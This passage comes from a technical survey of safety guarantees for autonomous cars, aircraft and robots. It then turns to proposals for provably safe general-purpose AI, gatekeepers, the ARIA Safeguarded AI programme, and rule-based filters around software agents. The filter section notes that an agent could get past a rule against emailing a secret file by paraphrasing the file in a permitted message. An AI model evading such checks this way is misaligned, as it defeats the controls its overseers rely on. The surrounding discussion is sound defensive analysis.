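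The paper tests two scores. One measures the disagreement among five networks. The other, SCOD, uses a single network to estimate how much a measurement differs from the training data. In the test, a simulated racing car had to pass an obstacle using laser readings. Its perception network was trained on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, while the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The car made 1,000 runs with each filter.

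| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second test, a four-legged robot used camera images in a scene washed out to imitate dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF.

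These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that the car is safe. The measurement-robust theorem requires the true error to stay within the allowance. With SCOD, the true distance lay within its estimated range in only 21% of time steps, so the theorem's main condition usually failed, even though the car avoided collisions. The paper therefore describes its safety assurances as empirical. If an unfamiliar image received a low score, its allowance would also be small, however large the error.

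The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers chose a more cautious setting that kept nearly all the unusual calibration measurements, the factor for distance more than doubled. The car then reached the goal in only 28% of runs, down from 96%, and got stuck in the rest. Neither setting caused any collisions.

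## When the guarantees hold and what evidence they need

Every method so far proves a conclusion from assumptions, and a real car is safe only if all the assumptions made about it hold at once. Engineers set out how the assumptions fit together in a *safety argument*. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes such an argument as a tree. The top is a claim about the whole system, the levels below are smaller claims that together imply it, and the bottom is the evidence for each smaller claim, such as a proof, a test report or an expert review. Engineers already use such arguments for nuclear plants and military aircraft in the United Kingdom.

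### One safety argument for the braking car

Suppose the car uses a barrier-function filter with a 2 m allowance for perception error. The top claim is that it stops for the lorry without harming anyone. The proof supports this claim if six assumptions hold throughout the stop, so harm requires at least one of them to fail. By the union bound,

P(harm) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + … + P(assumption 6 fails).

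The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | What supports it | Failures per 100,000 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: the equations describe how the car moves | Track tests at different speeds and loads | 10 |
| Brakes: they deliver at least 5 m/s² | Maintenance checks, estimates of road grip | 100 |
| Error bound: the distance estimate is never more than 2 m too high | Conformal prediction from 99,999 runs | 1 |
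| Operating domain: conditions resemble those of the calibration runs | Limits on weather and roads, detectors of unfamiliar images | 500 |
| Software: the computer carries out the proved controller on time | Code verification, independently checked proofs | 10 |
| Specification: "do not hit the obstacle" covers the harm that matters | Hazard analysis, accident records | 50 |

The total is 671 per 100,000, or 0.67%. Only the figure for the error bound comes from a theorem, and it contributes almost nothing. With 999 calibration runs instead of 99,999, the theorem would guarantee only that failures don't exceed 100 per 100,000, and the total would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.77%. Halving the figure for the operating domain, for example by keeping the car out of fog, would reduce the total to 0.42%.

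The true risk may be lower than the total, because a failed assumption does not always cause harm. For example, brakes that deliver 4.9 m/s² usually stop the car in time. But the largest figures are based on judgement and could be far too low. If conditions differed from those of the calibration runs in 5% of stops instead of 0.5%, the total would be 5.2%.

The figures also combine uncertainty about individual stops with uncertainty about the design. A wet road affects one stop at a time, whereas a software fault is present in every car or in none. A figure of 10 per 100,000 for software could mean that every car fails once in 10,000 stops on average, or that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the design contains a fault that makes every stop fail. A single test drive would reveal a fault that affects every stop, but testers would need about 30,000 stops without a failure to rule out a failure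 rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

### How a new controller changes the perception errors

The controller must also resemble the one used in the calibration runs. A new controller designed using the measured error bound takes the car into different states, where the errors may be larger.

Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the perception module calculates the lorry's distance from the angle between the horizon and the bottom of the lorry's wheels. At 40 m, this angle is 1.5/40 = 0.0375 radians. When the car brakes, its nose dips, so the wheels appear higher in the image and the lorry seems further away. The software corrects for most of the dip, but an error of 0.02° remains for each m/s² of braking.

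If the calibration runs use a cautious controller that brakes at 2 m/s², the distance estimate at 40 m is 0.8 m too high. Engineers then allow for an error of 0.8 m and install a controller that brakes fully at the last moment. This controller brakes at 5 m/s², which makes the estimate 2 m too high. Even with the 0.8 m allowance, it calculates 1.2 m more room than the car has, so it eases off the brakes when it should not. The conformal guarantee was correct for the cautious controller, but it does not apply to the new one because the new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

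A simple rule covers modest changes to the controller. If the new controller makes no set of runs more than ρ times as likely as before, a bound that used to fail with probability δ now fails with probability at most ρδ. For ρ = 10, keeping the failure probability to at most 1% takes 999 calibration runs instead of 99. But if a controller chooses its commands partly at random, and the new version makes some commands 10% more likely at each of 50 decisions, ρ can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The same guarantee would then need about 11,700 runs. In the braking car example, the cautious controller never braked fully, so no finite ρ exists and the rule gives no guarantee.

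Researchers have published several remedies, each with its own cost:

- **Repeating the calibration.** Jahanshahi and Chen recalibrate with the new controller until the bound stops changing. In the camera example, the second round gives a bound of 2 m. The larger allowance makes the car brake earlier but not harder, so a third round gives about the same bound. Each round needs fresh runs, and the early rounds use a controller without a valid guarantee, so they belong on a test track or in a simulator. In general, the bound may never settle.
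- **Measuring errors at fixed states.** Yang and colleagues' grid of fixed states avoids the problem, but at the cost of many measurements at every grid point. The grid must also include everything that the controller influences. A grid of distances and speeds would miss the effect of the dipping nose.
- **Taking the worst viewpoint.** Dixit and colleagues calibrate on whole environments, using the largest error from many viewpoints in each. The bound then holds whichever path the robot takes, but it must allow for bad viewpoints that the robot may never visit.

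### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often add a second sensor so that one failure does not cause an accident. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss the lorry in 1 of 1,000 approaches. If they fail independently, both miss it in one approach in a million. But heavy rain or a shared power supply can disable both. If a fraction β of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable every sensor, the probability p of a single failure gives

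P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two sensors fail | All of three sensors fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third sensor adds almost no protection if the sensors have any appreciable common cause of failure. Reducing the shared causes, for example by giving each sensor its own power supply, helps much more.

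Layers of protection can also share a design error. The braking car might have a barrier-function filter, a fallback controller and a predictive monitor, all designed for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the filter brakes too late, the fallback takes over too late, and the monitor wrongly predicts a safe stop. All three fail because they assume the same deceleration, even though they look independent on a diagram. A monitor that compares the car's measured deceleration with the commanded one could detect the error, though only after braking begins.

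Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different people make similar mistakes on them.

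### What testing can show

The earlier example of 300 clean test runs, which limited the failure rate to 1%, follows a general rule. N independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit on the failure probability of about

3/N.

The "3" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The same rule applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. One failure during the test raises the limit to 4.7/N. The system and its conditions must be the same in testing and in service.

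For large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. If engineers changed the software after a failure, they would strictly have to start the test again.

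Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs, but the rarest bugs take so long to appear that this doesn't meaningfully shorten testing. The second is to combine several separately written programs, each of which needs to be only moderately reliable if they fail independently. But showing by experiment that joint failures occur less than once per billion hours would take as much testing as for the system as a whole.

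Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational observer should believe after a failure-free test. For an observer who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, the probability that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

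t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 10,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure, but only a 1-in-100,000 chance of running a billion. Anyone confident that it will run a billion hours without failure must have had strong reasons before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice, redundancy or proof could provide reasons that strong.

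*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the statistics to cars. US traffic accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than that rate, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because testers would have to observe nearly 100 deaths.

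### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in US cities, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The table compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers. It includes every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
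|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death than its cars did, which implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for humans. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper limit of about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

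The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The published table combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers. The large fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but the mileage is too small to show this from deaths alone.

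Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Police records omit many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, so its advantage in serious injuries probably looks smaller than it is. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This favors Waymo in the comparison because an empty car has no occupants to injure, but it cannot explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

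TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that reached a similar conclusion. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

All of these results apply to a particular operating domain. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo is also entering new cities and testing its system on a new type of car, and miles driven in Phoenix are weaker evidence about a different vehicle in Denver.

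The aviation target is much further away. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than 0.4% of the three billion hours needed. The fleet added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, reaching the target would take nearly 400 years.

### How much testing a proof can save

Littlewood and Strigini's observer began with no opinion, but engineers who have proved a system safe have good reason for confidence before they test it. Suppose they are 99% sure that their safety argument is correct, in which case failures are too rare to matter. If the argument is wrong, the system fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After T hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is about

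0.01 × λ × e^(−λT).

The test would almost certainly have revealed a large λ, and a tiny λ does little harm, so the worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where the expression equals 0.0037/T. To reduce this to one failure per billion hours, the engineers need 3.7 million failure-free hours. To reach the same expected rate, they would need about 40 million hours if they were only 90% sure, and an observer with no initial opinion would need a billion.

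Prior evidence can therefore make an impossible test practical. A thousand aircraft could fly 3.7 million hours in about five months. But the saving depends on the 99% figure, which also needs evidence. The collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu passed most of the checks in the original Reluplex study, yet Bak and Tran later found flight paths on which the system led aircraft into near-collisions. To justify 99% from experience alone, engineers would need a record of about 300 similar safety arguments without a serious flaw. Safety arguments for learned perception are too new to have such a record.

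Proof also reduces the testing needed, because it divides one large question into smaller ones. Testers can check on a test track whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s², instead of waiting for thousands of broken-down lorries. There, 3,000 successful stops show with 95% confidence that the brakes fall short less than 0.1% of the time on surfaces like the track's.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of tests in which each stage checks an assumption made in the previous one. Engineers first run the controller in simulation, then on the spacecraft's own processor, which reveals timing problems. Next, they connect real sensors and actuators. Robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion then add real disturbances and sensor noise before the first test in orbit. In the paper's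 example, a neural network that controls which way a satellite points went through this process from simulation to orbit.

They address what they call a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust a system until it has been tested but will not let engineers test it until they trust it. They consider proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control because the proof methods handle only small state spaces and short time horizons. Their design instead uses a monitor that predicts declining performance and a safety filter that enforces hard limits.

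Testing the parts separately cannot check an assumption that nobody has listed, and it can miss failures that arise only when the parts work together. Engineers therefore still need tests of the whole system, even if they need far fewer of them.

### What certifiers accept in late 2026

Aviation authorities assign each component an assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Their rules for machine learning are still unfinished and mostly cover the less critical levels.

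The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not answered them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) told regulators from Asia and the Pacific that it wants evidence of safe performance within a declared operating domain, including robustness tests, checks on training data quality and monitoring in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will also prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation, so developers must retrain a network offline and document each change.

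EASA's guidance sets objectives but leaves open how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines state which tools and methods are suitable. A developer can submit a reachability proof, for example, but cannot know in advance how much weight the regulator will give it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the pilot makes the decision, the network needed only level D. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules.

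Both authorities are contributing to a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to level C, so it excludes a vision network whose errors alone could destroy an aircraft. In June 2027, the committee plans to publish an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

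According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network rather than on the finished network. The FAA wants developers to measure properties such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Conformal prediction and neural network verifiers can provide this kind of evidence.

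EASA and Collins tried such verifiers in a 2023 study of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last (summarized in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*). Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly endanger a flight. The study found that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests that even level A may be possible for networks with a few numerical inputs in fixed ranges, if proofs or extremely dense testing rule out unintended behaviour. He does not yet expect this for camera images.

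A safety filter may offer another way to certify a complex network. NASA and the FAA commissioned research on this idea, and *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a design for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a barrier-function filter could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections of the handbook they analyzed, they identified two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. One requires engineers to check that software does not contribute to hazards, and the other calls for a plan to verify every function.

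Their solution is to argue that the filter makes every command safe, so engineers no longer need to verify everything the network might do. For the first criterion, this works only for the hazards that the filter was designed to prevent. The required evidence is also extensive. To support the barrier function alone, engineers must provide, among other things:

- a specification of the safety limits, with approval from the responsible authority;
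- a model of the aircraft's motion, checked against more detailed simulations;
- limits on disturbances such as wind;
- the delays and rates of the control system;
- a mathematical derivation that experts have reviewed.

Many of these items correspond to assumptions in the braking car's safety argument. The work proposes how to meet the criteria, and does not report that any authority has certified an aircraft this way.

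In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, a new standard for AI in road vehicles, recommends formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a process in which a safety engineer first identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into a concrete limit, and a formal methods specialist writes the limit in a form that a verifier can check. By contrast, IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in plants such as refineries, does not consider neural networks.

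## Extending the guarantees to general-purpose AI

Each system discussed so far does one job. A filter for the braking car needs equations for the car's motion and a formula for its stopping distance. A general-purpose AI system may write software, advise patients and control a robot arm, so it has no fixed physical system to model and no single type of accident to avoid. Some researchers still want safety proofs for such systems.

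### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) generalizes this aim. It calls a system *guaranteed safe* if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

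| Part | Braking car | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for distance and speed | Everything relevant that the system can affect, including people |
| Specification | The margin h never falls below 0 | Limits on the probability of harm, ideally set by public deliberation |
| Verifier | Reachability analysis or a barrier-function proof | Any method that gives a proof or a quantitative bound |

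The world model is more general than a plant model in one important way. For each state and action, it can return a whole set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution covers randomness with known odds, and the set covers ignorance to which nobody can attach odds. The car with worn brakes was a simple case, because its controller allowed for every braking strength between 60% and 100%. The guarantee then has to hold in the worst case:

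P(harm) ≤ δ for every possibility in the set.

The verifier can check the AI system in advance or check each output before anyone acts on it. If it checks each output, the AI can remain a black box, like the unverified controller behind a safety filter. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring whether the world model still matches reality and keeping a trusted backup controller, which amounts to a Simplex architecture.

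"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and automated searches for failures fall between 1 and 5. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, because they limit either how much of the input space remains unchecked or the probability of failure. The paper grades specifications from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything humans want in every context. The braking car's proof combines a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification, which an engineer wrote by hand for a single limited property.

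### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than humans. They propose that dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesizers, drones and the chips that run AI, should contain tamper-resistant hardware that blocks operation without a valid proof of safety. Software would carry its own proof, an approach known as *proof-carrying code*. If a terrorist tried to use AI to design a virus, these checks would block the design software, the synthesizer and the drones meant to spread it.

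Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy for proofs, so they want neural networks to discover algorithms that other AI tools would then rewrite as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned addition into a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Unlike addition, however, most of what people ask of a language model has no exact specification.

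"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" bases its argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. The paper's argument is that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find that sequence.

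This is correct for a finite machine with an exact description, since one could in principle check every state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Even if a proof or a violation exists, the proof may be too long for anyone to find, or the violation too obscure for any attacker to find. The theorem also applies to the description, whereas an attacker works on the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to address this with proofs about hardware, but they list the necessary models of tampering and sensors among the unsolved problems.

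### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, for example that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

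Their reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 94% for the 600 steps of a minute's driving and 37% for 10,000 steps. The formula is valid, but engineers have to estimate ε from evidence rather than derive it from a proof, as with most of the figures in the braking car's safety argument. Estimating it is hardest for powerful AI, because its use is likely to create unprecedented situations, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out.

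Dickson also says most advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the promise is a quantified limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair account of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but it fits Tegmark and Omohundro less well, since they write about guaranteed control and what an AI provably cannot do.

An older objection, which Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate wherever today's AI operates, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The proponents have the better argument here, because the hazards that threaten the braking car, such as wet roads, are ones that current physics already covers.

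### Modelling people

Modelling people is a much more serious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case.

This can work for physical movement. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s, and the specification requires the car to be able to stop before any pedestrian could reach its lane. Someone 8 m from the lane needs four seconds to reach it, which is just long enough for a car at 20 m/s to stop. Someone 1 m away needs half a second, so the car must slow to 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. The proof is sound, but a car that slowed this much for everyone near the edge of the pavement would be of little use in a city.

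Conversation has no obvious counterpart to a maximum walking speed. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, almost every message could lead to harm and the verifier would reject it. If the model rules out some reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a commenter on that post asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion does not answer this, so the critics have the stronger case wherever an AI system acts mainly by influencing people.

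Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more broadly that the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. But a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can correct mistakes along the way. Strong assurance also requires humans to be able to inspect the model.

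### A formula for harm

Even with a perfect world model, a safety guarantee would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the car brakes so hard that it bruises a passenger. This outcome has utility 0.9, and the default, an uninjured passenger, has utility 1. The late braking caused harm if the car could have braked earlier and more gently, but not if the only alternative was a crash. With a default of 0.8, the bruise would not count as harm in either case. Someone has to choose the utilities, the default and the alternatives, and each choice can change whether the outcome counts as harm. The paper calls the definition a starting point and acknowledges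 that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

Engineers could use a simpler measure instead, such as the number of complaints about a medical chatbot. But a system that optimizes strongly for such a measure may satisfy it without avoiding harm, for example by persuading patients not to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a capable system may have to be highly accurate. Most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, as they note, but an error in that statement matters more when the method is meant to prove safety than when it is meant only to reduce risk.

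*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young) argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental barriers, and reports ongoing work proving that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness does not by itself rule out verification in practice, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the best tools solve most of the problems in the annual competition.

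### Narrowing the claim

The proponents' strongest reply is to restrict the claim to tasks that people can model and specify well. Dalrymple and colleagues list examples whose requirements are far easier to write down than "do no harm": computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

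Software offers the best evidence for this narrower claim. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The commenter on Ammann's post asks what share of economically valuable work such tasks would cover. Another comment there calls the idea of useful, sound approximations for the wider ambition "risible". In reply, a commenter agrees that much of the plan is immature but considers the work on software security worth saving.

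Despite its title, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) takes a similar position. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and favours a mixture of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture, so the two sides disagree less about verified software than about whether formal verification can ever cover an AI that deals with the whole world.

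### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the idea in practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's plans have since become narrower, but it originally intended to let AI control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which would check each action against a world model and a specification.

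ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million set aside for that team went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

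Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. One of these models pharmaceutical supply chains and drew on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

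ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that theoretical work also continues, including on *supermartingale certificates*, which are closely related to the stochastic barrier functions described earlier. The programme has not shown that a gatekeeper can make a general-purpose AI safe. Its shift towards software supports the critics' view of where proof works best, but ARIA attributes the shift mainly to the speed of AI progress and does not say that the mathematics failed.

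### Filters around robots and software agents

Using a safety filter doesn't require understanding the AI it supervises. This makes filters attractive for *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Physical AI* treats them as a main type of general-purpose model for robots that handle objects. These models are far too large for the verifiers described earlier.

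Suppose such a model moves a robot's gripper towards a glass it must not touch. If the gripper is 10 cm away and must stay at least 2 cm away, then h is 8 cm. With α = 2 per second, the barrier condition limits the approach speed to 16 cm/s. If the camera may overestimate the distance by up to 3 cm, the limit falls to 10 cm/s.

However, the filter uses only distances, so it can keep the gripper away from the glass but cannot identify pouring bleach into the glass as dangerous. A second neural network could label dangerous objects and actions, but the guarantee would then depend on those labels, just as the car's guarantee depends on its distance estimates.

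The RESETTLE method described earlier made such robots succeed more often in simulation. But it detects likely failures instead of enforcing a safe set, so it does not bound the probability of a collision.

Engineers can also place a filter around a software agent, an AI system that uses tools such as email, databases and payment services. The filter is a program outside the AI that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before carrying it out. Suppose an agent may spend at most £500 a day and proposes five payments of £120 in one day. A rule that keeps a running total blocks the fifth payment, which would raise the total from £480 to £600, whereas a rule that checks each payment separately would allow all five. If every payment goes through the filter, and the filter has no bugs, the agent cannot exceed the limit however it reasons.

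Such rules have an advantage over rules for vehicles because the checker can read the exact total from its own records and needs no camera. But the rules cover only what the checker can recognize. A rule against emailing a secret file does not stop an agent from paraphrasing the file in a permitted message.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for checkers of this kind. A result of Alan Turing's shows why such limits arise. Suppose a program performs a long calculation and deletes a database if the calculation ever finishes. The program is safe only if the calculation runs forever, and Turing proved that no general method can always determine whether a calculation will do so. A checker can still be sound if it rejects every program it cannot prove safe, but it will then reject some safe programs, just as a cautious shield blocks some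 safe movements.

### What researchers have proved about language models

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Checking them one by one is impossible, so most proofs cover only a small region around one input.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for verifying that the most likely next token of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The method bounds the scores of 20 leading tokens with zonotopes and uses a cruder limit on how fast scores can change for the other 50,237. The researchers tested 50 inputs for each size of change. They also checked the output of BERT-tiny, a 4.4-million-parameter model that classifies the sentiment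 of film reviews.

In one setting, the method certified that small changes would not alter the top token for two GPT-2 inputs, but a deliberate search then found changes that did. The paper describes this as a violation of soundness, so the method does not yet give a reliable proof in every setting. The changes were tiny, at most 0.001 in these two cases, while replacing one word with another usually changes the numbers far more. A guarantee that the top token stays the same also does not establish that an answer is true or harmless.

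*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that writes sequences of engineering operations. The transformer got every sequence in its test set right, but if it picks each operation at random according to its own probabilities, it can produce a different plan on the next run. The method turns the possible continuations into a Markov chain and uses PRISM, the model checker from the taxiing study, to calculate how likely the plan is to break a rule.

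The result is an interval that certainly contains the true probability. A simple way to obtain one is to follow only the likelier continuations. Suppose these account for 98% of the total probability, and rule-breaking plans make up 0.5 percentage points of that. Either all or none of the remaining 2% could break the rules, so the true probability of a violation lies between 0.5% and 2.5%. Following more continuations narrows the interval. The method works for a short plan with precise rules, but the number of continuations grows rapidly with the length of the text.

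*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates types of transformer to simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are already well understood. Existing verifiers can also handle transformers themselves. Ladner and colleagues list transformers among the networks that the software behind α,β-CROWN supports. The larger obstacles are the size of modern language models and the lack of a formula that defines a good answer. Verifiers face the same specification gap with images.

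### When AI writes the proofs

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while a program of 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Splitting a problem into parts makes the search much smaller. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible combinations, but two separate proofs with 20 choices each have about two million in total.

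AI is good at this kind of search, and users have to trust only the small checker, as with verifiers that output their proofs. But users have to trust the code of an AI-written verifier such as Vibecheck unless it also outputs its proofs.

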